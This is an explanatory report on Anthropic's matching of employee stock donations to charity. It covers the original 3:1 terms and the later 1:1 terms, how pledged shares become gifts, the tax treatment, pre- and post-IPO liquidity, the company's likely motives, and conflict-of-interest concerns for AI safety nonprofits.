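# Anthropic's matching of employee equity donations: its original terms and why it was offered

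## What did Anthropic offer its early staff, and who could take it up?

In its early years Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, told job candidates that it would match their donations of company stock to charity three to one, on up to half of their equity grant. It offered later hires a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of their grant. Those who already had the original offer kept it, so both sets of terms are now in effect.

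Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has its headquarters in San Francisco. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before listing, gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic listed in November 2026. The company and its bankers priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) in Fortune. Anthropic by then had 5,300 employees, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable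 windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

None of that was expected when people first read about the match. They were considering a job at a small private company whose stock they could not sell and might never be able to.

### Stock as pay, and the charities that can receive it

Start-ups pay partly in stock because they are short of cash and compete for staff with richer companies. Issuing new shares uses none of the company's cash, though it leaves each existing owner with a slightly smaller part of the company. The shares become valuable only if the business does well, which gives employees a reason to stay and help it succeed. Anthropic describes its own practice similarly. In *Global Senior Equity Program Manager*, its advertisement for the person who would run the scheme, it seeks someone to design equity programs that "attract, retain, and motivate top talent".

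An equity grant is company stock, or the right to acquire it, that an employee receives as part of their pay. It usually takes one of two forms, and the advertisement asks applicants to know both. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. An employee who uses that right exercises the option, and gains if the share is then worth more than the fixed price. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise that the company will give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions. The employee pays nothing for the share itself.

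Either way, the employee earns the grant gradually by staying at the company, a process called vesting. American start-ups commonly spread this over four years. On an even four-year schedule, someone with a grant of 4,000 shares who left after one year would keep 1,000 and lose the rest. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no public market for them. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity to charity, and expected to give away most of the rest, wrote before the listing that they had not yet had a chance to sell any of it.

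A 501(c)(3) charity, named after a section of the US tax code, is an organisation that US tax law recognises as charitable, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Universities, food banks and research institutes can all qualify. In return, the law forbids these organisations to campaign for or against candidates for office and limits how much they may lobby. These restrictions led the employee who pledged half to wonder later whether the pledge had been a mistake, since political giving might do more good than the tax advantages and the match combined.

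A donor-advised fund is an account at a 501(c)(3) charity. The donor gives assets to the account irrevocably, can claim the tax deduction then, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. This suits people who want to give but have not decided where. The money can stay in the account for years after the gift is complete for tax purposes because, as Canelakes points out, donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement. Pollard reports that Anthropic works with providers of such funds, including a company called Daffy.

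### The advertised wording

Anthropic announced the original terms in a list of benefits on its job board. The list included "Optional equity donation matching at a 3:1 ratio", with a limit of "up to 50% of your equity grant". Anthropic has since replaced that text, but it survives because readers of a forum for effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where the evidence suggests their money does most good, copied it into their comments. The terms mattered to these readers because many of them expected Anthropic's staff to become large donors to the causes they cared about.

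One of the copies appears under a forum post from 2022. Forum readers also cite a February 2023 comment for the 3:1 ratio, and the two may be the same comment, since people can comment on old posts. Anthropic was therefore advertising the match by February 2023, and quite possibly in 2022. The match could plausibly date from 2021, when the company was founded, but the only source for that is a machine-written wiki, which is too weak to establish the date.

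Other sources support parts of the benefits line that outsiders copied into a comment. That line alone would be thin evidence for a commitment this large. The ratio has the better support. Anthropic filed the plan's documents with its S-1, and Canelakes reports from them that the company matches pledged shares 3-for-1 for longer-serving employees. The support for the 50% limit comes from the employee already mentioned, who described half as the most that the match would cover.

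Anthropic had reduced the offer by about January 2025. A forum reader who visited its careers page found a 1:1 ratio and a limit of 25%, but remembered the ratio being 3:1. The reader described the cut as recent and mentioned rumours of a fundraising round at a $60 billion valuation, which dates the comment to the first weeks of 2025. The change therefore came between February 2023 and January 2025, and towards the end of that period if the reader was right to call it recent.

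Anthropic has kept the new wording since. A copy of its careers page stored in July 2025, *Join the team making AI safe*, offers matching "at a 1:1 ratio, up to 25% of your equity grant". A later version of the page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, has a rewritten introduction and hiring advice but the same line on matching.

Anthropic lowered both the matching ratio and the maximum donation it would match, so the largest possible match fell by more than the ratio did. When an employee donated the maximum under the original terms, Anthropic gave one and a half times the size of the employee's whole grant. The most it gives under the later terms is a quarter of the grant, or one sixth as much.

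Candidates who read only an individual job advertisement may have seen no figures for the match. The advertisement for the equity program manager, which predates the listing, ends with a short paragraph of benefits. It includes "optional equity donation matching" alongside vacation, parental leave and "lovely office space", but gives no ratio or limit. This wording would fit either set of terms, so an old advertisement like it could show that the match existed on a given date, but not whether the terms had been cut by then.

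### Who gets which terms

When the smaller offer appeared, forum readers wondered whether existing staff would lose the larger one. The best evidence that they kept it is again the plan documents that Canelakes describes. Anthropic filed them in October 2026, well over a year after the cut, and they still set two ratios, with the higher one for longer-serving staff. If Anthropic had moved everyone to 1:1, it would have had no reason to distinguish by length of service.

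There is also weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the forum discussion of early 2025, another reader replied with a link to what they called confirmation that early employees still had the match. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, was then working on a way to get cash to charities before Anthropic's staff could sell their shares. Its *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* gives a worked example with the $60 billion valuation and a 3:1 match, under which $25,000 of donated stock becomes $100,000. The example shows what people who dealt with would-be donors believed about the terms after the careers page had changed, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic had agreed to.

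The exact cutoff date is less certain. The end of 2024 is a reasonable estimate, because the new wording was on the careers page by about January 2025, but Canelakes describes the two groups as "longer-tenured" and "newer" employees, terms that don't specify a date. Someone who accepted a job in the last months of 2024 would learn more from their offer letter than from any public source.

The match probably does not cover the seven co-founders, because Anthropic advertised it to job candidates and they were never candidates. Neither the careers pages nor the press account of the plan documents makes this clear.

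| Group | Match | Limit | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who joined in 2024 or earlier | 3:1 | 50% of the equity grant | Ratio: plan documents, as reported by Canelakes. Limit: copied job-board text and one employee's account |
| Staff who joined later | 1:1 | 25% of the equity grant | Careers page of Anthropic; ratio also in the plan documents |
| The seven co-founders | Unconfirmed, probably none | Unconfirmed | Inference only: Anthropic addressed the offer to job candidates |

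Canelakes, describing the same documents, says about half of Anthropic's staff take part. That would be around 2,600 of the 5,300 employees in the Associated Press report, counting those on both sets of terms.

The size of the match depends heavily on whether the seven co-founders qualify: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares. If all of those shares had counted as equity grants on the original terms, half would have been eligible, and a threefold match on that half would have come to about 2.5 billion shares, or about 15% of the company. By comparison, Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned vehicle for giving that it announced in October 2026, received 846.8 million shares,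 or 5% of the company.

Forum readers had noticed this in early 2025. One said they would be surprised if the founders qualified for the 3:1 match, and another calculated that if they did, Anthropic could owe charities one and a half times the value of the founders' holdings. The TechCrunch estimate of the company's charitable commitments, which Canelakes cites, does not help settle the question because it leaves out the founders' giving. It counts the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match on those pledges.

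Separately from the employee program, each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic. The S-1, as Sataua reports, describes these promises as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when to give the money or to whom. An early employee's pledge under the matching program covers a smaller share of their stock, but the employee quoted earlier called theirs legally binding.

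### What the advertisements left out

A line in a list of benefits was too short to explain the program's rules, so a candidate who wanted to know what Anthropic was promising would have had to ask about several details.

Most obviously, the careers pages do not specify whether a gift must go to a 501(c)(3) charity, or whether a donor-advised fund, a foreign charity or a political group could qualify. The employee who pledged half of their equity promised it to 501(c)(3) charities, and seemed to assume that Anthropic would not have matched political donations.

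Anthropic's public wording gives no deadline either, and people outside the company have described the original terms in two ways. In one version, an employee could choose, on joining, to pledge part of their equity. In the other, the 3:1 ratio is safe for people who both joined and pledged while it was on offer. Under either version, someone who joined in 2022 but did not pledge at the time might have lost the better ratio. That person could still claim it if length of service alone decides the matter, as the press account of the plan documents suggests. The advertisements refer only to "your equity grant", in the singular, so they also do not make clear what happens to the further grants that companies often make to staff who stay.

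They also don't cover employees who leave. Unvested stock normally goes back to the company when an employee resigns, so they can't donate it. Someone who left after two years with half of their grant vested might reasonably ask whether the 50% limit applied to the original grant or to the part they kept, and whether the company would still match a gift they made after their last day. Under the original terms, the match could be worth more than the employee's own donation.

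It is also unclear whether staff outside the United States could use the match. Anthropic's July 2025 careers page lists it without stating whether it applied in every country. Anthropic was clearly addressing some staff abroad. The same list mentions "salary sacrifice programs" alongside the retirement plans, a British term for giving up part of one's wages in exchange for pension contributions, and the advertisement for the equity manager describes a job that spans "all global markets". The 501(c)(3) category belongs to American tax law, and an employee who pays tax in another country may get no relief there for a gift to an American charity.

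## How does a pledged share become a charitable gift?

An employee's pledge comes early in a process that can take years. The employee must first earn the shares and, if the grant is in options, pay for them. A charity or donor-advised fund then receives the shares, and Anthropic adds its match. Someone still has to sell the stock before an operating charity can spend the gift.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a donation-matching agreement among the fourteen material contracts filed with the S-1. Canelakes, who took the matching ratios from it, does not report when a pledge becomes irrevocable or when the company hands over its own shares. Daffy, the fund provider that works with Anthropic, publishes its usual procedure for private stock. This procedure is a reasonable guide to the missing steps, though Anthropic may have agreed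 to different terms.

### A grant of 1,000 shares

Suppose an employee is granted 1,000 shares, stays long enough to earn them all, and gives the most that Anthropic will match. Under the original terms, the employee pledges 500 shares and Anthropic adds three for each one.

| | Original terms | Later terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in the grant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shares the employee pledges | 500 | 250 |
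| Shares Anthropic adds | 1,500 | 250 |
| Shares charity receives | 2,000 | 500 |
| Shares the employee keeps | 500 | 750 |
| Value of charity's shares at the $83 listing price | $166,000 | $41,500 |

The most that charity can receive from matched shares and the match combined is four times as large under the original terms as under the later ones. A later hire could also give 500 shares, but Anthropic would match only the first 250, so charity would receive 750 shares instead of 2,000.

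These figures leave out taxes and the price of exercising options, both of which reduce what the employee keeps.

### From the grant to the transfer

The advertised limit is a fraction of the "equity grant", which suggests that Anthropic measures it against all the shares the employee was promised, not just those that have vested. If so, an employee granted 1,000 shares could pledge 500 before owning any. On an even four-year schedule, 250 shares vest in the first year. If half of those go to charity, the employee has given 125 and still owes 375. It is unclear whether Anthropic expects employees to give half of each batch as it vests, or lets them give their first vested shares and keep the later ones.

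Employees with options have to exercise them before donating, because companies rarely let staff transfer the options themselves. Exercising means paying the fixed price and sometimes tax on the difference between that price and the share's current value. Before the listing, employees would have had to find this money without being able to sell the shares on a public market. One forum writer, looking for a tax adviser for friends and with Anthropic's employees in mind, wanted someone who understood both the taxation of options before a listing and gifts of stock through donor-advised funds, and doubted that a general accountant would do.

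Employees don't have to exercise RSUs, but they normally owe income tax on the value of the shares when the company delivers them. Many private companies delay delivery until the business is listed or sold. If Anthropic did this, employees with RSUs had no shares to give before November 2026, however long they had worked there.

Employees cannot donate private shares whenever they choose, because the transfer needs the company's cooperation. In its *Private Stock Donation Program*, Daffy first agrees terms and timing with the company and obtains the board's approval. It then asks which employees want to give, receives their stock, and assigns it to their individual accounts. Daffy recommends running the program after a tender offer, an organised chance for a private company's shareholders to sell some of their shares, because employees who have just sold stock may have a larger tax bill to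 offset.

Once the transfer is complete, the shares belong to the charity that runs the donor-advised fund.

### Anthropic's side of the gift

Anthropic makes the match in Class N common stock, according to Pollard. The company's S-1 describes Class N shares as having the same rights as the publicly traded Class A shares, except that they carry no votes unless the law requires them. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell its matched shares at the market price, but it will have almost no say in how Anthropic is run while it holds them.

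Most donors care more about who decides where the matched shares go. Daffy's *For the First Time, Companies Can Match Employee Giving* describes a company match that goes directly into the employee's own fund. If Anthropic follows this model, the early employee in the example can recommend grants from all 2,000 shares, including the 1,500 that were never part of their pay. People who worked on ways to spend Anthropic donations assumed something similar. In the worked example in Manifund's proposal, an employee directs both the stock she gave and the stock the company added.

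It is less clear when Anthropic makes its match. Canelakes writes that the company matches "pledged shares", while Pollard writes that it matches employees' gifts. Both may be loosely describing the same rule. But if the pledge triggers the match, charities could receive Anthropic's 1,500 shares well before the employee's 500. If the gift triggers it, an employee who delays giving also delays three times as much stock from the company.

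### Pledges and completed gifts

A person can be bound to give shares that no charity yet owns. The employee who called their pledge legally binding later worried that it had been a mistake, which suggests they could not easily withdraw. But this is one person's description of the agreement, and it leaves open who could enforce it. Before enforcing a promise to a charity, American courts often ask whether the charity gave something in return or relied on the promise. A promise to Anthropic might be easier to enforce, since the company would be giving the match in return.

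Part of the pledged stock is very probably in donor-advised funds already, though some writers outside the company treat all of it as if it were. According to a forum writer who relied partly on private information, when Anthropic's staff sold shares in early 2026, they also directed their donor-advised funds to sell $250 million of Anthropic stock. The funds could only have sold shares they already held.

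Charities are very unlikely to own all of the pledged shares yet. Newer employees take part too, and someone who joined in 2026 would have earned little or none of their grant by November. Pollard adds that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An estimate of the total staff have pledged is therefore larger, perhaps much larger, than the value of the shares charities own today.

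Rijo found another sign in the S-1 that charities hold Anthropic stock: two irrevocable proxies that give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes on charitable shareholders' shares. The proxies are weak evidence about the employee program, because the shares may have come from someone other than employees. Pollard recounts that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. The proxies probably do not concern the match either, at least if Anthropic has always made the match in Class N stock, which carries almost no votes.

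### Tax on the donated stock

An employee who wants to support a charity usually does better to give shares than to sell them and give the cash. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that donors can deduct the full market value of the stock and avoid tax on its rise in value. According to Daffy, donors of private shares must have held them for more than a year to get the full deduction. For shares held for less time, the deduction is generally limited to roughly what the donor paid.

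If an employee sells a share worth $83 that cost them $3 for tax purposes, the gain is $80. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, the tax is about $19, which leaves about $64 to donate. If the employee donates the share itself, the charity receives the full $83 and the employee can deduct $83. The advantage is smaller for shares from RSUs, because the employee has already paid income tax on their value at delivery and avoids tax only on the later gain.

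Federal law also limits how quickly donors can use the deduction. For appreciated stock given to a public charity, it normally cannot exceed 30% of the donor's adjusted gross income in one year. Donors can carry any excess forward for five more years, after which it expires. An employee with a modest salary and a very large holding might therefore lose part of the deduction by giving everything at once. Some members of Congress want to reduce the tax benefit for donors. Their main objection, according to UCLA Law, is that the government never collects tax on the stock's gain in value.

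It is not clear how these rules apply to the match, and neither UCLA Law nor Daffy settles the question. An employee who never owned the 1,500 matched shares ordinarily couldn't deduct them, and Anthropic might deduct them as its own gift. But the company gives them because of the person's job and may put them into an account that the person advises, which makes the gift look a little like pay. I expect the match to be treated as Anthropic's gift rather than as pay.

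### Selling before the listing

A donor-advised fund that holds mostly private stock has very little to grant, because working charities need cash for salaries and supplies. For most of Anthropic's history, the company rarely let anyone sell its shares, so the fund could not raise that cash by selling them.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in early February that Anthropic was arranging a sale of employee shares. It opened later that month and let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as their first such opportunity, five years after the company's founding. Employees offered fewer shares than the program could have bought, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto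 Shares* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

The forum writer with private information put the staff's own sales at $5 billion, with a limit of $10 million per person before tax. Donor-advised funds sold $250 million, which was also a limit, and the writer believed that staff would have had their funds sell more without it. The writer did not know whether Anthropic or the fund provider had imposed it. If these figures are right, at least $750 million of the $6 billion went unused while donor-advised funds with stock to sell were reaching a cap.

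Employees who did sell could use the proceeds to exercise any options they still held instead of giving the money away. Exercising appealed to anyone who expected the price to keep rising, and it started the one-year holding period for a later gift. But it also turned scarce cash back into shares that were hard to sell.

Manifund (2025) had proposed a way round the problem a year earlier. In its example, an employee called Alice wants to give $100,000 to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Her stock and the match on it total about 1,200 shares, worth $100,000. Another donor, Dave, puts $100,000 in cash into the same system, and the two swap. Alice can send the cash to MATS immediately, and Dave can decide where the proceeds of the shares go once they can be sold. If the stock rises fivefold by a listing in 2028, Dave has $500,000 to give away.

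Alice gives up that growth, and Manifund gave several reasons she might accept this. She may already hold plenty of Anthropic stock and want some protection against the company doing badly. Charities may also be able to use money better now than later, particularly if Anthropic's success would bring them many more donors. Manifund added that Alice's values might change by 2028, and that she need not leave every decision to her future self. Dave gets a stake in a company he could not otherwise invest in.

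The swap required Anthropic to agree to match and transfer the stock. By late April 2025, Manifund had recorded that the company was not very interested and was pursuing a different arrangement with donor-advised funds. Anthropic's valuation then rose about 25-fold in under two years. The share price rose by less because the company issued new shares, but under the swap Alice would still have exchanged her shares for a small part of what they were soon worth. Dave would have had to give that growth to charity, though perhaps not to causes Alice would have chosen.

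### After the listing

The stock market listing created a public market for the shares, but most employees could not use it straight away. They are subject to a lock-up, a period after a listing when existing holders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. Canelakes reports that the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, which would take it to about the middle of May 2027, and that it could end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. The co-founders may have to wait up to 365 days to sell or transfer some of their shares.

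The restriction covers gifts as well as sales, so an employee with vested, pledged stock may still be unable to donate it. The value of the gift can change a good deal while the employee waits. The 2,000 shares in the example were worth about $194,000 at the close of the first day's trading and about $175,000 two trading days later.

After the lock-up, a fund can sell its shares and hold cash, but it has no deadline for passing the money on. A private foundation, by comparison, must normally pay out about 5% of its assets each year. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, told Pollard he expects the younger generation to give more quickly than earlier donors. He knows these donors well, but he also sells them the accounts.

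The last step also requires a charity that will accept the money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it had usually been stricter in practice, and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

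## Why would an AI safety company match its staff's gifts of stock?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained the match as a way to attract people who care about public benefit. His remarks don't explain why the original terms were so generous or why the company later cut them, so explanations of those choices rest on circumstantial evidence. Critics worry that the match will make safety nonprofits depend on money from the company they assess.

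### What Amodei has said

TIME's May 2024 interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* gives the clearest explanation. Asked what he had set out to achieve with the company's culture, Amodei began with the match. He thought it would tend to attract "employees for whom public benefit is appealing", because Anthropic's stock grants look like a better deal to them. He added that the match doesn't stop staff from having financial incentives, "but it helps to set the tone".

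This is good evidence of what Amodei thought the program did by 2024, but weaker evidence of why the company started it up to three years earlier. A note that TIME inserted into his answer gives the limit as 25% of an employee's equity, so he may have been describing the later terms.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help society through the economic disruption. He objected that many of them, especially in technology, now regard philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, though the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American program against HIV, have each saved many lives. He then mentioned the co-founders' pledges, the staff's pledges of shares worth billions, and the company's commitment to match them. He presented the match as an example of what rich people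 should do, but did not say why the company decided to offer it.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't explain the match either. Its stated purpose concerns how it develops AI, and it could pursue that without giving any stock to charity.

### The founders' background in giving

Some of the founders were interested in philanthropy long before they had a company. According to Pollard, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told a Hertz Foundation event in April 2025 about a car journey he and Amodei shared as doctoral students. They were on their way to an event for an academic fellowship, and spent the journey discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. Kaplan joked about how much "largesse" they had to give away. The fellowship was presumably the Hertz, since the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* lists Kaplan as a 2005 fellow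 and Amodei as a 2007 fellow.

Transformer reports that at least two of the seven founders, Amodei and Jack Clark, have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It also reports several other links to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and co-founded both GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Ben Mann, whom Transformer calls a co-founder although he isn't one of the seven usually named, explained in a 2019 post why he identified as an effective altruist.

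The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. A forum reader observed in early 2025 that Anthropic's founders never brought it up in interviews and denied belonging to it when journalists asked. By then the association was awkward, because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's leading donors, had gone to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022. If Anthropic designed the match in 2021 or 2022, it probably did so before its leaders had much reason to keep their distance. Their pledges also suggest that they still believe in giving on a large scale, even if they reject the label.

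This makes it likely that the founders knew many people who already planned to give away much of what they earned, but it doesn't show that the founders created the match for effective altruist reasons.

### Recruiting people who meant to give

A match is worth most to someone who intends to donate anyway. Some candidates may value a share they donate as much as a share they keep. Without a match, a grant of 1,000 shares is worth 1,000 shares to them, however they divide it. Under the original terms, they could keep 500 and donate 500, and the match would bring the charity's total to 2,000. The same grant would then be worth 2,500 shares to them, and a rival without a match would have to offer two and a half times as much stock to compete. To a candidate with no interest in charity, the grant would still be worth only 1,000 shares.

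Anthropic could therefore make a much better offer to the people it most wanted without raising everyone's pay. This is close to Amodei's explanation, and there is some evidence that the company looked for such people among effective altruists. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. But the conference was years after Anthropic first offered the match, and many of the employees may have gone for their own reasons.

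OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is a better comparison. Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reported for The Verge that OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity to attract staff. It let employees donate in 2021 and 2022, then stopped. In 2024, after employees had sold about $1.5 billion of shares to SoftBank, OpenAI told them to expect another donation round soon, but then put it on hold indefinitely. It announced a round in November 2025, which one source said was about 18 months late. Employees had to decide quickly, although the company strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser first.

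The frustration that Field describes shows that some AI workers cared a lot about this benefit. People who had received six-figure grants in 2019 could now have millions of dollars to donate, but only if the company let them. Anthropic promised both to allow donations and to add stock of its own, and Field describes no such match at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and started their company the same year as OpenAI's 2021 round. They may have wanted to improve on a benefit they knew, but this is a guess based on the timing. The claim that OpenAI used donations for recruitment comes from a single unnamed source.

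Recruitment explains why Anthropic would offer a match, but it doesn't explain the ratio as well. People who planned to give away half their income might well have joined a company with a safety mission even if it had matched their gifts only 1:1, or not at all. About half the staff take part, according to Canelakes. The offer could have attracted people who already planned to donate, or it could have persuaded people who hadn't.

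### Securing the gift before the money arrived

Anthropic may also have wanted employees to commit while their shares were still hard to sell and uncertain in value. It is easier to promise half of shares that may turn out to be worthless than to give up half of a fortune. A 3:1 match gives people a strong reason to promise early, and at least one employee describes their pledge as legally binding.

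Effective altruists call this problem value drift and have worried about it for years. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, told Transformer that it had happened even to leading figures. Wealthy people in general also give reason for concern. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, said that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all at first, partly because they are busy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth.

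Anthropic's founders probably knew these arguments, but there is no direct evidence that they designed the match in response. Their own pledges suggest otherwise, because those are larger but revocable. People mainly concerned with binding their future selves would probably start with the larger sums. The company may also have had a practical reason to ask staff for firm commitments, such as needing to know how many shares to set aside.

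### Paying in stock

Matching donations in stock let Anthropic, then a young company, promise very large sums without spending cash. It needed its cash for computing power and had less of it than its competitors. Amodei told TIME that by May 2024 Anthropic had raised "high single-digit billions" of dollars, while its rivals had tens to hundreds of billions. Anthropic had far less when it first offered the match, and could not have afforded to give three times an employee's donation in cash.

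The shares were also cheap then compared with later prices. The match would cost the company's owners much only if the company succeeded, and then they would be rich enough to bear the dilution. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic later showed to prospective investors, before the listing, included a large non-cash expense for these gifts.

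Anthropic could have used the same shares to pay staff more or to raise money, so low cost can explain how it afforded the match but not why it wanted one. The founders also can't have thought the stock nearly worthless if they expected it to attract anyone. The match appealed to candidates because the shares might become valuable, which would also make the match expensive.

### Showing that money wasn't the only motive

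Amodei's remark about setting the tone suggests that he wanted the match to influence Anthropic's existing employees as well as potential hires. In the same interview, he said he wanted everyone there to be thinking about the company's public purpose. When colleagues routinely give away half their stock, a new employee learns something about what the company values.

A reputation for generosity could also make outsiders trust Anthropic more. The company sells AI while warning that it may be dangerous, and people often dismiss such warnings as marketing. Staff who have promised much of their stock to charity seem less likely to be giving these warnings to get rich.

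For several years, though, Anthropic did little to impress outsiders with the match. It listed the match among its job benefits, sometimes without the figures. Amodei mentioned the scale of the staff's pledges in his 2026 essay, long after the original offer. Participation is also voluntary, so a job at Anthropic doesn't show that someone has pledged anything. Shaping the company's own culture is the more plausible aim, and the only one of the two that Amodei has described.

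### Why the offer shrank

When the smaller offer appeared on the careers page, a forum reader who wanted to design a similar scheme asked whether anyone knew the reason. Nobody in the discussion did, and no stated reason has emerged since.

The change may have come earlier than that discussion suggests. TIME published its note about the 25% limit in June 2024, so Anthropic had probably cut the offer by then, and some people who joined later in 2024 may have the smaller match. But the note doesn't mention the ratio, which Anthropic could have lowered at a different time from the limit.

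Staff growth is the most obvious explanation for the cut. Fortune reported that Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 by late 2025. Under the original terms, every 1,000 shares Anthropic granted could oblige it to give away another 1,500. A company could accept that for a small early team but not for thousands of people. If Anthropic made the cut by June 2024, most of this hiring was still to come, so its managers would have been planning for growth rather than reacting to it.

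A rising share price is a weaker explanation than it seems, because companies usually set a new employee's grant as an amount of money. When the price goes up, each new employee receives fewer shares and the company has fewer to match. But the higher price may have let Anthropic hire people without such a generous match. Early candidates were taking a gamble on the stock, which had become more attractive by 2024.

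Anthropic was also hiring different kinds of employees, including what Fortune calls "an army" of salespeople, customer support engineers and marketers. If these hires were less likely than earlier staff to plan on giving away their pay, a 3:1 match would have done less for recruitment.

### Does giving away stock remove a conflict of interest?

People at Anthropic make decisions in which safety and revenue can conflict, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. An employee who owns stock may lose money by choosing caution. Donating the stock removes the personal gain, but the employee still has a reason to want a high share price because it determines how much their chosen charities receive.

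The match makes this interest larger. In the earlier example, an employee who cares equally about their own shares and the charity's has an interest in the value of 2,500 Anthropic shares instead of 1,000. They might feel more comfortable wanting the price to rise, because most of the money would go to good causes.

A forum reader raised this problem with someone who had recently joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character. The reader thought a basic precaution for people in such a job was to avoid having huge sums at stake if their findings suggested that it was unsafe to continue. The new employee agreed that the conflict was real and that the losses could be very large if the company dropped out of the race to build advanced AI. But they planned to accept the equity for the time being because they wanted to be able to donate, support a family and choose future work freely. They would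 reconsider if their role or the wider situation changed.

They also considered having Anthropic pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash at the same total value. If it did neither, safety staff could refuse their stock, but they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable. That pay gap might push talented people who care about both safety and money towards capabilities work.

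The employee who pledged half of their equity replied more bluntly. They accepted the conflict because they thought it had little effect on their decisions and the money could do a lot of good. They had considered giving up all of their equity, but mainly so that the company would have at least one employee visibly free of this bias. They hadn't noticed the value of their shares influencing them when they argued internally for measures that would cost Anthropic money. They thought their friends, colleagues and secure, prestigious job distorted their judgement far more.

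Another reader objected that people often don't notice what influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. The employee's other argument is harder to answer. Other staff hold far more stock than any one person and will give much of it to similar causes, so the employee estimated having 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without owning any shares. If that is right, the argument supports the critics as much as the company, because refusing equity achieves little and the conflict of interest extends to anyone who hopes Anthropic's donors will fund the causes they care about.

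### Nonprofits that assess their donors' employer

The conflict is more serious when the charity's job is to check Anthropic's work. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities in its models. The new version provides for outside reviews of its safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on it, wrote in a post that Transformer quotes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to be reviewers.

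A reviewer could therefore own no Anthropic stock and still have a budget that depends on it. METR refuses gifts from AI companies and their executives, which deals with part of this problem. Its formal rule is looser than its usual practice and would still allow gifts from most Anthropic employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from large AI companies, according to Transformer. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from those companies' employees. Even a strict policy may be hard to enforce, because donor-advised funds generally let people give anonymously.

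Critics also fear that the money will influence which research gets done, even if no donor asks for anything. A forum commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Another argued that they would favour technical research because they assume more money and talent can make very powerful AI safe. Groups that want to stop its development would then get little. Transformer also wrote that PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, was unlikely to receive much of the money.

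The match's design may add to this bias. Anthropic may match only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, as the employee who pledged half seemed to assume. If so, when an early employee gives $1,000 of stock, a research institute would receive $4,000 but a lobbying group would receive only $1,000. An employee who considered lobbying twice as effective per dollar would still do more good, by their own estimate, by funding research. One writer who shared the critics' concern therefore urged other donors to move their money from safety research to political advocacy.

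The result may be less one-sided. Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI, particularly if staff give through GiveWell, whose top charities provide things like malaria medicine and bed nets. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's employees to mostly keep their pledges. He would be very enthusiastic about them spending the money to improve their own industry, which they understand better than most donors do. But he warned that paying people to hold you accountable is risky, and that donors will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry faces some form of accountability.

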